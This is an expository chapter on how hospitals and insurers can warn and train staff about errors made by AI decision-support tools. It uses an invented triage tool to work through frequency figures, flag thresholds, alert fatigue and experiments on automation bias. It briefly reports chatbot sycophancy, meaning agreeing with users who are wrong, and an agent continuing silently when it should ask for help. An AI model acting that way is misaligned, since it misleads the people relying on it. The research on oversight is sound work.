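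A good hazard description names something staff can see. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, radiologists complained that AI for chest X-rays repeatedly raises false alarms about nipple shadows and the leads of heart monitors. Any radiologist can recognise these at a glance. A description such as "images with atypical features" would cover the same errors but wouldn't help radiologists recognise them.

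### Stating how often it happens

Adjectives are a poor way to state frequency, because people read very different numbers into them. Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004) told heart patients about side effects of a cholesterol drug. Those who read that constipation was "common" put the chance at 34% on average, and those who read the actual figure, 2.5%, put it at 8%. For a much rarer side effect, patients who read "rare" guessed 18%, when the true figure was 0.04%.

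Counts such as "3 of every 100 letters" are clearer, as long as the sheet uses the same base throughout. A reader comparing "1 in 40" with "3 in 200" has to do arithmetic, and may wrongly think the second rate is higher because 3 is more than 1.

The writer also has to decide what to count. Suppose that the tool has only two classes, that 200 of the hospital's 2,000 daily letters are urgent, and that the 60 errors consist of 40 urgent letters marked "routine" and 20 routine letters marked "urgent". All of these statements are then true:

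- Of every 100 letters, the tool gets 3 wrong.
- Of every 100 letters it marks "routine", about 2 are urgent.
- Of every 100 urgent letters, it marks 20 "routine".

The developer's brochure will probably feature the first figure. A nurse needs the second when she sees "routine" on the screen, and the third shows what happens to sick patients if she stops checking. A hospital that had seen only the first figure might add a second reading before writing any sheet.

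### Stating what nobody knows

"No known problems" can mean that somebody looked hard and found nothing, or that nobody looked. An operator should act differently in each case, so the sheet needs different wording for each. "Not available" on the nanomaterial sheets was ambiguous in the same way.

| What the hospital did | What to write | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Checked 300 letters for details from another patient's letter and found none | "Tested and not found in 300 letters. It could still happen in as many as 1 of every 100." | "The tool does not mix up patients." |
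| Never ran the tool on discharge summaries | "Not tested on discharge summaries. Do not use it for them." | "No known problems with discharge summaries." |
| Heard from one nurse that the class changed when she reopened a letter | "Seen once, cause unknown. If it happens to you, set the class yourself and report it." | "In rare cases, the class may change." |

"Rare" is wrong in the last row because one report doesn't establish a rate, and staff may have missed or not reported other cases.

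The "1 of every 100" in the first row comes from the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularised among doctors in 1983. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. At the usual 95% confidence, the highest rate compatible with a clean test is the p that makes this chance 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n. If specialists check 300 letters and find no failures, the rate could still be 1 in 100, or 20 letters a day across the hospital. To lower the limit to 1 in 2,000, they would have to check 6,000 letters without finding a failure, which would take 200 hours at two minutes per letter.

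The rule assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the ones the tool will handle, and that the checker would have noticed a failure. Three hundred letters from the same clinic, all on the same template, may provide only as much evidence as a much smaller, more varied sample.

Some developers fear that such admissions will reduce trust in them. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Giving a numerical range around a figure reduced trust in the figure and its source only slightly, while a vague verbal statement that the figure was uncertain reduced trust more. In a 2020 review, Gustafson and Rice found that error ranges and probabilities had neutral or positive effects, but that reports of experts disagreeing tended to have negative ones. The hospital and the developer should therefore try to settle their differences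 about the tool before the sheet goes out, or explain what they disagree about and what nurses should do meanwhile.

Experiments with AI have mostly measured trust in the system, not in whoever issued the warning. In Cabrera and colleagues' experiment, descriptions of failures did not significantly change how much people trusted the AI. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with an AI search engine. When its answers began with "I'm not sure, but...", people had less confidence in it and agreed with it less often. Warnings are meant to reduce trust in wrong answers, and these people also gave more correct answers.

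None of this shows how nurses would react to an employer who admits to not understanding its own tool. Staying silent is also risky, because nurses who find the failures themselves will wonder what else their employer has left out. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes that, in earlier controlled studies, the accuracy people observed often influenced their reliance more than the accuracy they were told. So after a week without a visible error, the "3 of every 100" figure may no longer feel true to nurses.

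Writers who admit that something is unknown should also explain whether it matters. Barrett and colleagues propose that people who decide whether to deploy an AI system keep a register of what they do not understand, noting whether each gap affects the decision. An operator sheet could also list each gap, with an instruction in place of the note. *Facts label for transparent communication of AI Risks in mental health technology* applies a similar rule to evidence, requiring that if no research supports a product, this be stated explicitly on the label.

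### A sheet for the triage tool

The sheet below uses the invented hospital's figures and fits on one page.

| Triage tool: what can go wrong | |
|---|---|
| What it is for | Proposing "urgent" or "routine" for referral letters from family doctors. You decide. Do not use it for discharge summaries: nobody has tested it on them. |
| How often it is wrong | About 3 of every 100 letters. Of every 100 urgent letters, it marks about 20 "routine". |
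| Known failures | **Symptom in a PS:** it gives the wrong class for about 90 of every 100 such letters. **Handwritten dates:** it can misread them. We have not counted how often. **Patient's record:** it sees only the letter, so it misses anything the doctor left out. |
| What we do not know | We cannot explain most of the errors. A letter with no PS and no handwriting can still get the wrong class. Once, the class changed when a nurse reopened a letter. We do not know why. |
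| Signs of trouble | The class does not fit the symptoms you have read. The class changes. You see another patient's details (not found in 300 letters, but possible). A filled box does **not** mean that the tool is sure. A blank box means that it could not read the scan. |
| What to do | Before you accept "routine", read the reason for referral and the last lines of the letter. If you disagree with the tool, use your own class. You do not need permission. Send every suspected cancer letter for a second reading, whatever the tool proposes. |
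| Whom to tell | Helen Marsh, triage office, extension 4410. Ring at once if an urgent patient may have waited or you see another patient's details. Otherwise note the letter number and what was wrong. |
| Date and version | Sheet 4, 5 October 2026, for tool version 2.3. If your screen shows another version, ring Helen before relying on this sheet. |

The sheet leaves out the training data and the AUC. The hospital should keep these on file, along with the evidence behind each figure, for the committee that buys and monitors the tool. Anything the law requires the developer to supply can go in the same file.

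Staff need enough time to follow the instruction under "What to do". Reading the reason for referral and the last lines takes perhaps 20 seconds per letter, or about 17 minutes for 50 letters. If the hospital plans the shift as though accepting a proposal took no time, nurses will skip the check by mid-morning, however well the instruction is worded. Similarly, if the insurer's sheet tells claims handlers to open every accident report, but the insurer sets their quota as though they open none, the sheet mainly protects the insurer when something goes wrong.

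According to *Accelerating health system innovation*, besides using the page, Duke's team interviewed users of its sepsis tool, held group discussions and let staff send written comments through the application. At the invented hospital, Helen Marsh would have to write the fifth sheet when a nurse reports something new or the developer releases version 2.4. A few nurses should try the draft of each edition on real letters before it goes out.

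## Warnings shown while the system is in use

A nurse may read the operator sheet once and then handle 50 letters a day for months. She can see a warning on the screen while she is deciding about a particular letter, when she needs it. But she will see such warnings far more often than the sheet, and people stop noticing what they see all the time.

### The stages between a warning and an action

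Researchers who study warnings often use the communication-human information processing (C-HIP) model, which the psychologist Michael Wogalter and colleagues developed in the 1990s. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) describes it as a chain that starts with whoever issues the warning and ends with what the reader does. If the triage tool sometimes displays "Low confidence. Exercise caution." in small grey type beside the urgency class, that warning could fail at any of seven stages.

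| Stage | What has to happen | How the triage warning can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The nurse trusts whoever issued it | She assumes the developer's lawyers wrote it |
| Channel | It reaches her by a route she uses | It appears on desktop computers, but she works on a tablet |
| Attention | She notices it and reads to the end | The urgency class is large and red, and the warning is small and grey |
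| Comprehension | She understands what may be wrong | She thinks "low confidence" means a blurred scan |
| Beliefs and attitudes | She accepts that it applies to her | The tool has been right all week, so she thinks the warning is over-cautious |
| Motivation | Checking seems worth the trouble | Thirty letters are waiting, and her manager counts how many she finishes |
| Behaviour | She does the right thing | She opens the letter but doesn't know which part to check |

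Any of these stages can stop the process, as Conzola and Wogalter (2001) point out in *A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace*. Small losses at each stage also compound. If nine out of ten nurses who reach each of the last five stages get through it, only 59% of those who started the five stages act on the warning (0.9^5). Larger type would help the nurses who overlook the warning, but not those who read it and had no time to check.

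Mayhorn and Wogalter's *Preface to the Special Issue* presents a later version of the model that separates noticing a warning from continuing to pay attention to it. This version also includes the reader's characteristics and surroundings, such as poor lighting or other people. In a triage office, the surroundings might include a ringing phone and a colleague who clicks past every warning.

A warning may not always need to change what people know or think in order to change what they do. *The effects of warnings and an educational brochure* describes an experiment in which researchers observed how people sat at their computers. An on-screen warning that interrupted people led them to correct their posture more than a brochure did. Questionnaires suggested that the warning worked by getting people's attention, and that it might not have needed to change their knowledge, attitudes or motivation.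 That is plausible for posture, since most people know how to sit up straight and can do it in a second, but a nurse who has to decide whether a referral is urgent needs more than a reminder.

According to Wogalter and colleagues, a complete warning has a signal word such as "CAUTION", a description of the hazard, its consequences and an instruction. The writer can omit any part that the others make obvious. "Low confidence. Exercise caution." has no consequence, and its instruction is too vague to follow. For a letter with a postscript, the software could display this instead:

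> CHECK: This letter has a postscript. The tool often misses symptoms mentioned there, which could delay care for an urgent patient. Read the postscript before you choose a class.

### The effort of complying

People are much more likely to obey a warning when obeying it is easy. In field experiments by Wogalter's group in the 1980s, a sign warned that a door was broken and could injure people. Hardly anyone obeyed unless there was another door a few steps away. *Your attention please*, a trade article in ISHN, describes a study in which workers handling hazardous chemicals used gloves and goggles more often when these were in a drawer beside the chemicals than when they were across the room. In a laboratory experiment, Wogalter, Allison and McKenna (1989) also found that people were more likely to comply with a warning if they saw somebody else comply, and less likely if they saw somebody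 ignore it.

A warning in an AI tool is easier to act on when the evidence is on the same screen. The triage software could open the letter at the postscript, so that a nurse needs only a few seconds to check it. The claims handler has a harder time checking if she must log in to a second system to find the original accident report. Adding a link to the report could help her more than rewording the warning several times.

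These experiments involved doors and protective equipment, where it is obvious whether someone has complied. A nurse checking an AI's proposal can open the letter, glance at it and accept the proposal anyway. Making the check easier doesn't guarantee that she will do it carefully, but she can't do it at all if it takes more time than she has.

### Habituation and alert fatigue

Habituation means that people notice a warning less the more often they see it. Wogalter and colleagues suggest rotating several versions of a warning, which increased knowledge of the hazards in a study of labels on alcoholic drinks. Hospitals have a related problem called alert fatigue. Clinicians get so many alerts, most of them irrelevant, that they start dismissing them without much thought.

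The best evidence comes from prescribing software, which warns doctors about allergies, drug interactions and unsuitable doses. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that 112 primary care clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. Most of these alerts come from fixed rules rather than a trained model, but too many warnings are a problem for a busy reader in either case.

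A high override rate may mean that clinicians are ignoring useful alerts, or that the alerts are not useful. Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined 157,483 alerts at American outpatient clinics. Clinicians overrode 53% of them, including 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about kidney function. When the researchers reviewed a sample, they judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides. A hospital that looked only at the override rates would miss that clinicians were usually right to override the allergy alerts and usually wrong to override the kidney alerts.

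Rotating the wording won't help much with alerts like the allergy ones, because clinicians have correctly learned that these alerts are rarely useful. The hospital would do better to remove alerts that almost never change a decision, which might also draw more attention to the kidney alerts.

### General disclaimers

Many chatbots display "AI can make mistakes" under their output. This is a general disclaimer because it appears with every output, right or wrong. A nurse checking 50 AI-written letters cannot use it to decide which ones to read closely.

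Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a disclaimer against two other interventions in an online experiment with 400 people. Each participant answered two hard logic questions from an American law school entrance test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered once alone, then saw advice from the language model GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers made the advice wrong about half the time. One group saw only the advice. The others saw one of these:

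- a disclaimer that reminded them to verify the information;
- highlighting on the words that the model had generated with low probability;
- advice that argued for an answer without stating it, so that people had to work it out.

The table shows what people did on the logic questions when the advice differed from their first answer.

| What people saw | Switched to wrong advice (over-reliance) | Rejected right advice (under-reliance) |
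|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 56% | 34% |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% |
| Highlighting | 38% | 48% |
| Answer not stated | 37% | 42% |

Highlighting and leaving the answer unstated each significantly reduced over-reliance. Both also appeared to make people reject more right advice, though that increase could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved people's ability to tell right advice from wrong, measured as the rate of following right advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice. This ratio rose from 1.17 to 1.62.

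In the jar task, no intervention improved the ratio. People who had to do the last step of the calculation themselves moved towards bad advice in 57% of cases instead of 85%, but they also ignored good advice in 33% of cases instead of 9%. Some probably decided finishing the calculation wasn't worth the effort. No intervention significantly changed the accuracy of the final answers in either task.

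The disclaimer's success on the logic questions may be due to chance. It was the only significant result among 12 comparisons of this ratio, and at the usual threshold about one comparison in 20 is significant even when there is no real effect. Each person also saw the disclaimer only four times, too few for habituation to set in, and Bo and colleagues doubt that a fixed disclaimer would keep working in long-term use. Their participants also gave an answer before seeing the advice, while the triage nurse sees the proposal first.

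General caution also does more harm when a system is usually right. Suppose a disclaimer makes nurses 10 percentage points less likely to accept any proposal. Among 1,000 proposals with 30 errors, they would reject 3 more wrong ones and 97 more right ones. If they read the letter behind each rejected proposal before choosing another class, they mostly lose time. If they reject proposals without reading the letters, because they trust the tool less, they will make new mistakes. The hospital can leave a disclaimer on the screen, since it takes up only one line, but shouldn't count it as a safety measure.

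### Warnings about the case at hand

A case-specific warning appears only on some outputs, so it can show the operator where to look. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues tested one kind in everyday use. Their browser extension sends each chatbot reply to a second language model, usually from a different company, to check for problems such as invented facts or unjustified certainty. If the model finds one, the extension displays a small flag under the reply. Forty-five frequent chatbot users had the extension for two weeks. It recorded problems without showing flags in the first week, then showed them in the second.

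In the second week, the extension flagged 43.9% of replies. Of the 45 participants, 44 said that it had made them more aware of possible harms, but their behaviour changed little. In the first week, people questioned, checked or challenged 8.7% of the replies with hidden flags. In the second, they did so for 10.8% of those with visible flags, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study had no control group, so something other than the flags could have caused even that small rise.

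Some participants also relaxed when no flag appeared. One felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged", and another said that without the tool they sometimes didn't think to check. How much a missing flag should reassure someone depends on how accurate the system is. Elangovan and colleagues tested theirs on 100 conversations they had labelled by hand, and it matched their labels on whether there was a problem 75% of the time. An independent person matched them 71% of the time, so people also often disagree about what deserves a flag.

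The flags were probably too frequent as well. The extension flagged 69% of replies in conversations about physical health. At that rate, a flag adds little to the general advice to be careful with medical information from a chatbot. Users rated 80% of the flags for overconfidence helpful, but only 42% of those for human-like language.

### The 2026 trial with physicians

Stronger evidence for case-specific warnings comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial that Qazi, Ali and colleagues posted as a preprint in June 2026. It tested a remedy for the problem studied in an earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which had tested whether wrong advice lowers AI-trained physicians' scores.

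Seventy-two physicians in Pakistan worked through six written patient cases. All had at least ten hours of training in using language models. For each case they could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had planted a clinically significant error in three of the six. Half the physicians, chosen at random, also saw two cues:

- a figure for ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, meant to remind them that it makes mistakes;
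- a confidence score and a traffic light for the particular recommendation.

According to Lahore University of Management Sciences' registry entry for the trial, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software used the average to set the traffic light. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was at or above that level but below 100%, and green if it was 100%. One of the three raters was therefore the model that had supplied the recommendation.

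Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the answers. According to a copy of the registry entry on the website Syfrah (2026), they gave up to 18 points for the leading diagnosis and smaller amounts for other plausible diagnoses, relevant findings and next steps. The physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016), but the true benefit could be anywhere from barely noticeable to substantial.

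Both cues appeared together, so the trial cannot show which of them worked. An overall accuracy figure made little difference in the experiment by Behzad and colleagues, which suggests that the traffic light caused most of the effect here, but that experiment used a different task and different people. The trial also cannot show whether the effect lasts, because the physicians took part in one supervised session of about 75 minutes and saw only six recommendations.

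The score also combines several things, so a higher average doesn't show how much of the improvement came from physicians rejecting wrong advice more often and how much came from their making better use of right advice. Half the recommendations were wrong, which makes a red light much more believable than it would be in a tool with a 3% error rate.

The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for the models to detect, because GPT-5.1 was not judging its own mistakes. A model may give its own mistake a high confidence rating, and other models trained on similar data may agree with it. Before relying on the light, a hospital should find out how often it turns red when the hospital's own tool makes a real error.

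### A flag on 1,000 letters

Suppose the invented hospital adds a flag to the triage tool. The flag appears on 80% of wrong proposals and, by mistake, on 10% of right ones. Of 1,000 proposals, 30 are wrong and 970 are right.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Right proposals | 97 | 873 | 970 |
| Total | 121 | 879 | 1,000 |

Only 24 of the 121 flags, or 20%, are on wrong proposals. False flags outnumber correct ones because far more proposals are right than wrong. The flag is still useful. If reading a letter in full takes two minutes, reading all 1,000 takes about 33 hours and finds at most 30 errors, while reading the 121 flagged letters takes four hours and finds up to 24.

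Each nurse sees about six flags a day, and on average nearly five are false. On about one day in four, all six are false. A nurse may conclude that the flag is broken, although it is working as designed. The hospital should tell nurses in advance that about one flag in five marks an error, so that four false ones in a row don't surprise them.

The flag's benefit depends on how nurses respond to it. Suppose that before the hospital introduced it, nurses caught 12 of the 30 errors by reading some letters closely. With the flag, they read every flagged letter and stop reading the rest. If they recognise each error they read, they catch 24. After a few months of mostly false flags, they open only half the flagged letters and catch 12, the same number as before the flag. If they open only a third, they catch 8, fewer than they caught without it.

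The hospital can avoid some of this by asking nurses to keep reading the key lines of unflagged letters, as the operator sheet already does. The hospital should never describe an unflagged letter as "safe" or mark it green, because six of the 879 unflagged proposals are wrong and the nurses have no other warning about those.

### Setting the threshold

Most flags appear when a score reaches a threshold that somebody has to choose. A lower threshold catches more errors but adds false flags. The middle row below shows the flag described above, and the other two rows are invented alternatives.

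| Threshold | Errors flagged | Right proposals flagged | Flags per 1,000 letters | Share of flags on errors | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 2% | 34 | 44% | 15 |
| Middle | 80% | 10% | 121 | 20% | 6 |
| Low | 95% | 30% | 320 | 9% | 1 or 2 |

A useful way to compare thresholds is by how many extra errors the extra flags catch. Lowering the threshold from high to middle adds 87 flags and catches nine more errors, which takes about 19 minutes of reading per additional error. Lowering it from middle to low adds 199 flags and catches four or five more, which takes nearly 90 minutes each.

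A flag is worth raising if p × H is greater than c, where p is the chance that a proposal is wrong, H is the harm if the error gets through, and c is the effort of checking, measured in the same units as H. If a check takes two minutes and an average error takes staff an hour to put right later, the software should flag proposals with more than a 1 in 30 chance of being wrong. On these figures, the middle threshold justifies the extra reading it creates, but the low one doesn't. The hospital should set the threshold a little higher than the formula suggests, because each false flag also makes nurses less likely to act on the next true one.

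For a patient with suspected cancer, H is far larger than an hour of staff time, so checking is worthwhile even when p is tiny. The hospital therefore has every letter about such a patient read twice instead of depending on a flag. The threshold could also be lower for proposals of "routine" than for proposals of "urgent", because a sick patient who waits usually comes to more harm than a healthy one who is seen early.

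The hospital has to revisit the threshold whenever the tool changes, even if the tool improves. Suppose an update reduces the errors from 30 per 1,000 proposals to 10, and the flag still appears on 80% of wrong proposals and 10% of right ones. It would then appear on 8 wrong proposals and 99 right ones, so only 7% of flags would be on errors. Nurses would find the flag much less helpful after the update.

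All of this assumes that the software can produce a meaningful score, which it may not be able to do for a poorly understood hazard. Once somebody has found a trigger, the software can look for it directly. If it could recognise letters with an important symptom in the postscript, about nine out of ten flags would be on errors. A simple search for "PS" would raise more false alarms, because many postscripts contain only pleasantries such as holiday wishes, but nurses can dismiss those quickly.

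### When to interrupt and when to block

An interruption forces the operator to respond before she can continue. Since every interruption makes the next one easier to dismiss, the hospital should save them for cases where the harm is serious, the flag is right reasonably often, and the operator can do something about it. For other cases, a mark beside the urgency class is enough.

Wogalter and colleagues conclude that warnings work best close to the hazard in time and place. The triage warning should therefore appear when the nurse is about to accept a class, not when she logs in. For a supervisor of AI agents, the warning has to appear before the agent acts. A message that the agent has just emailed the wrong customer comes too late to prevent the mistake, even if it is formatted as a warning.

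The warning should also name an action that the operator can complete on the spot, such as "Read the last lines" or "Compare the amount with page 2 of the claim". "Use your judgment" is not specific enough, because operators already do that. If nobody can think of an action, the warning probably belongs on the operator sheet, or the software should withhold the output.

Sometimes the software should stop the action instead of warning about it. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) proposes a design with both a warning and an automatic stop for ships that refuel with hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks, an AI system forecasts how the gas will spread and shows control-room staff a map with the uncertainty of each forecast, so that they can act early. A separate emergency shutdown, which does not use AI, closes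 the valves when the gas reaches a flammable concentration, regardless of the forecast or whether anyone is watching. A shutdown is expensive and disruptive, so an earlier warning is still useful. Flehmig and colleagues tested the forecasts on recorded experimental data and not with operators, so their results don't show whether staff would react in time.

An insurer could divide the work similarly, letting its agent draft payouts freely while the payment system blocks any amount above a fixed limit until a person approves it. The limit should not depend on the agent's own confidence estimate. Approval requests should also be rare, because a supervisor who gets 200 a day and finds nothing wrong with the first 150 will start approving them unread, making the block as ineffective as a warning that people ignore.

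Blocks can also do harm when the rule is wrong for a particular case. Strom and colleagues (2010) tested one on clinicians who tried to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin together with an antibiotic that can dangerously increase its effect. An alert that was almost impossible to bypass led clinicians to drop the order 57% of the time, compared with 14% in the control group. The researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately. Staff therefore need a fast way round a block in emergencies, such as a senior colleague who can release the order by phone. But if anyone can get past it with one click, clinicians will soon treat it like every other alert.

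## Training operators on the system's failures

If the hospital can spare an hour or two of each nurse's time for training, a trainer could explain that the triage tool makes mistakes and show slides of a few. Or she could hand out old letters alongside the tool's proposals, some of which are wrong, and let the nurses discover which errors they miss. The reviews of safety training by Burke's and Robson's groups differ on how much practice adds, and neither was about automated advice. Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology has compared the two approaches directly.

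### Telling people about failures or letting them meet some

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes an experiment in which 24 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The researchers later excluded one student for not following the procedure. The system ran by itself until something broke, such as a valve. An automated aid then raised an alarm, named the fault and suggested how to deal with it. The students could check the aid against the system's own readings, but each reading disappeared ten seconds after they clicked on it, and they had two side tasks to keep up with.

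All the students spent a four-hour session learning to find and fix faults by hand. In the next session, the researchers introduced the aid, told everyone it could fail and warned them to cross-check it. The aid then handled all ten practice faults correctly for half the students, but raised no alarm on two of the ten for the other half. Students in the second group had to record every fault, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute unit how many they had detected, so that nobody could overlook the missing alarms.

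The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid raised no alarm for the tenth or thirteenth, misdiagnosed the fourteenth, and handled the rest correctly.

| | Only told of failures | Told, and met missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while no alarm was showing | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
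| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Students who had practised were much better at noticing the first fault for which the system raised no alarm, though each group had only about a dozen students. The warning alone did very little, since four in five of the students who had only heard it overlooked that fault. By the second missed alarm they had caught up with the students who had practised, presumably because the first had taught them what the others learned in training.

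Employers can't skip training and rely on operators to learn from the first failure on the job. In the hospital, that failure harms a patient, and the nurse may never find out about it. In the simulation, a neglected fault soon drove the readings far out of range, but a nurse who accepts a wrong "routine" sees nothing unusual, and the patient's complaint may reach a different department months later.

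The last row of the table is less encouraging. Students who had practised with missed alarms checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than the others, and they followed the wrong diagnosis just as often. By then, all the students had met two missed alarms in the test itself, but this experience didn't protect them from the aid's error either.

The group also tested practice with wrong diagnoses, in studies published in 2006 and 2008. The 2008 experiment, by Bahner, Hueper and Manzey, again had 24 participants and used the same kind of simulation. Some saw rare wrong diagnoses during training, and the others were only told that the aid could fail. Bahner and colleagues summarise the 2006 results as showing that people who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not look at the system more often while no alarm was showing. This is the reverse of the result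 for missed alarms. Even so, 21% of the participants in the 2008 experiment followed a wrong diagnosis in the test, and they tended to be the ones who checked least.

Practice therefore helped only with the function that had failed. This is partly sensible, since an operator has better reason to doubt an aid's alarms if they are unreliable but its diagnoses have always been right. But trainers then have to cover each function separately, as Bahner and colleagues recommend. If the triage tool both proposes a class and flags doubtful letters, nurses need practice with wrong classes, including some that the tool didn't flag. Supervisors of AI agents need to see an agent propose a wrong refund, and also see one carry on silently when it should have asked for help. An outage drill, which many hospitals already hold for their computers, probably doesn't prepare anyone for a system that keeps running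 but gives wrong answers.

### The first failure and the second

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports a larger experiment on wrong diagnoses, with 88 engineering students. All had passed a test of their manual skills, and the researchers told them always to cross-check the aid. For half the students, the aid's first diagnosis in the main session was wrong. The aid then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses in a row before a final wrong one. The table shows how many students followed that final diagnosis.

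| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier wrong diagnosis | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| One earlier wrong diagnosis | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

A single early failure cut the errors from nine to two. It also reduced students' trust in the aid, which recovered only after about 20 correct diagnoses. Their checking did not decline in the meantime. Over the longer sessions, students who had met a failure looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others. How much nurses say they trust the tool may therefore be a poor measure of whether they check it.

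How long the benefit lasts is less clear. Nearly all of the difference in errors came from the shorter sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses, three students erred in one group and two in the other, numbers too small to show whether the effect fades or persists. At an error rate of 3%, a nurse sees about 32 correct proposals between wrong ones. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, a fuller account of the same experiment, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) caution that the laboratory study had only a few hours to produce effects that take months or years to develop at work.

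The researchers also stopped the simulation after the final diagnosis and asked students what they had seen. Of the 11 who had followed the wrong diagnosis, six had not checked all the necessary readings. Four had checked them all but could not correctly report what they showed, and three of those four remembered the nitrogen flow as normal when it was far too low. Only one knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. In another experiment in the same article, students who spotted a wrong diagnosis slowed down sharply at the readings that didn't fit, while most of those who missed it had clicked through the necessary readings at their usual pace.

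Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Telling nurses to "always open the letter" does not prevent it, and a log of which letters they opened cannot detect it. At least during practice, a trainer could have nurses point to the sentence in the letter that supports the class before they accept it. None of the Berlin experiments tested this, but nurses would find it hard to do without reading the letter.

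### Can training prevent automation bias?

Manzey also co-wrote the best-known review of the subject, which seems to contradict his group's results. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) conclude that automation bias affects beginners and experts, individuals and teams, and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". They also conclude that simple practice does not overcome complacency.

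The review and the experiments conflict much less than they first appear to. No training in these experiments prevented the bias in everyone, since two of the 44 students who had already met a wrong diagnosis still followed the next one. The experiments also support the review's view of instructions, because all the participants had heard the warning and some still showed the bias. More practice with a working system mostly teaches people that it works. The mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions to create that impression. A sales demonstration in which the tool gets every letter right probably has the same effect on nurses.

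Parasuraman and Manzey also find that complacency arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Training cannot remove those tasks or lower a claims handler's quota.

### Trained doctors and wrong advice

The first evidence people cite against AI training is often a 2025 trial of physicians in Pakistan. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, chosen at random, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

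Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% of cases with flawed ones.

These averages probably understate the harm from a wrong recommendation. Only three of the six cases contained an error, so if the whole loss arose in those three, it was about 28 points per case. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, a summary of the trial, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so its errors could not have misled the rest.

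The trial shows that people remain vulnerable even after 20 hours of training, more than most employers will offer to meet the AI Act's literacy duty. It cannot show that the training was useless, because every physician had received it and there was no untrained group for comparison. The two lower rows of this table are invented, and either could be true.

| | Score with error-free advice | Score with planted errors | Loss |
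|---|---|---|---|
| Trained physicians in the trial | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points |
| Untrained physicians, if the training helps | 84% | 60% | 24 points |
| Untrained physicians, if it makes no difference | 85% | 73% | 12 points |

To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to training or no training, and then to error-free or flawed advice. The 2026 trial of on-screen cues had no untrained group either. The 20 hours of training also covered AI in general, so even if such a course did not help, practice on the known failures of one tool still might.

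### Newer trials of AI training

Few recent experiments compare one kind of AI training with another. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) reports a closely relevant one. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with the user, even when the user is wrong. Sixty people ranked items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. They did this before and after a lesson on writing prompts. One group had a general lesson, and the other's specifically covered sycophancy.

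People's own mistakes carried over into the assistant's answers, which made both the advice and the final rankings worse. The intervention improved the advice by making the assistant copy people's wrong rankings less directly, but their mistakes still spread. Koyuturk and colleagues suspect that prompting and AI literacy are not enough without changes to the systems themselves. A claims handler might therefore ask the model what the accident report shows before telling it what she suspects.

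Other studies compared training with a control group but didn't measure whether people caught errors at work. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who played the part of a language model in an interactive exercise rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 on average, against 51.4 in the control group. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, perhaps because both had heard about AI's limitations. An employer that surveyed its staff after such a course would see higher self-rated literacy and lower trust, but still wouldn't know whether anybody could spot a wrong output.

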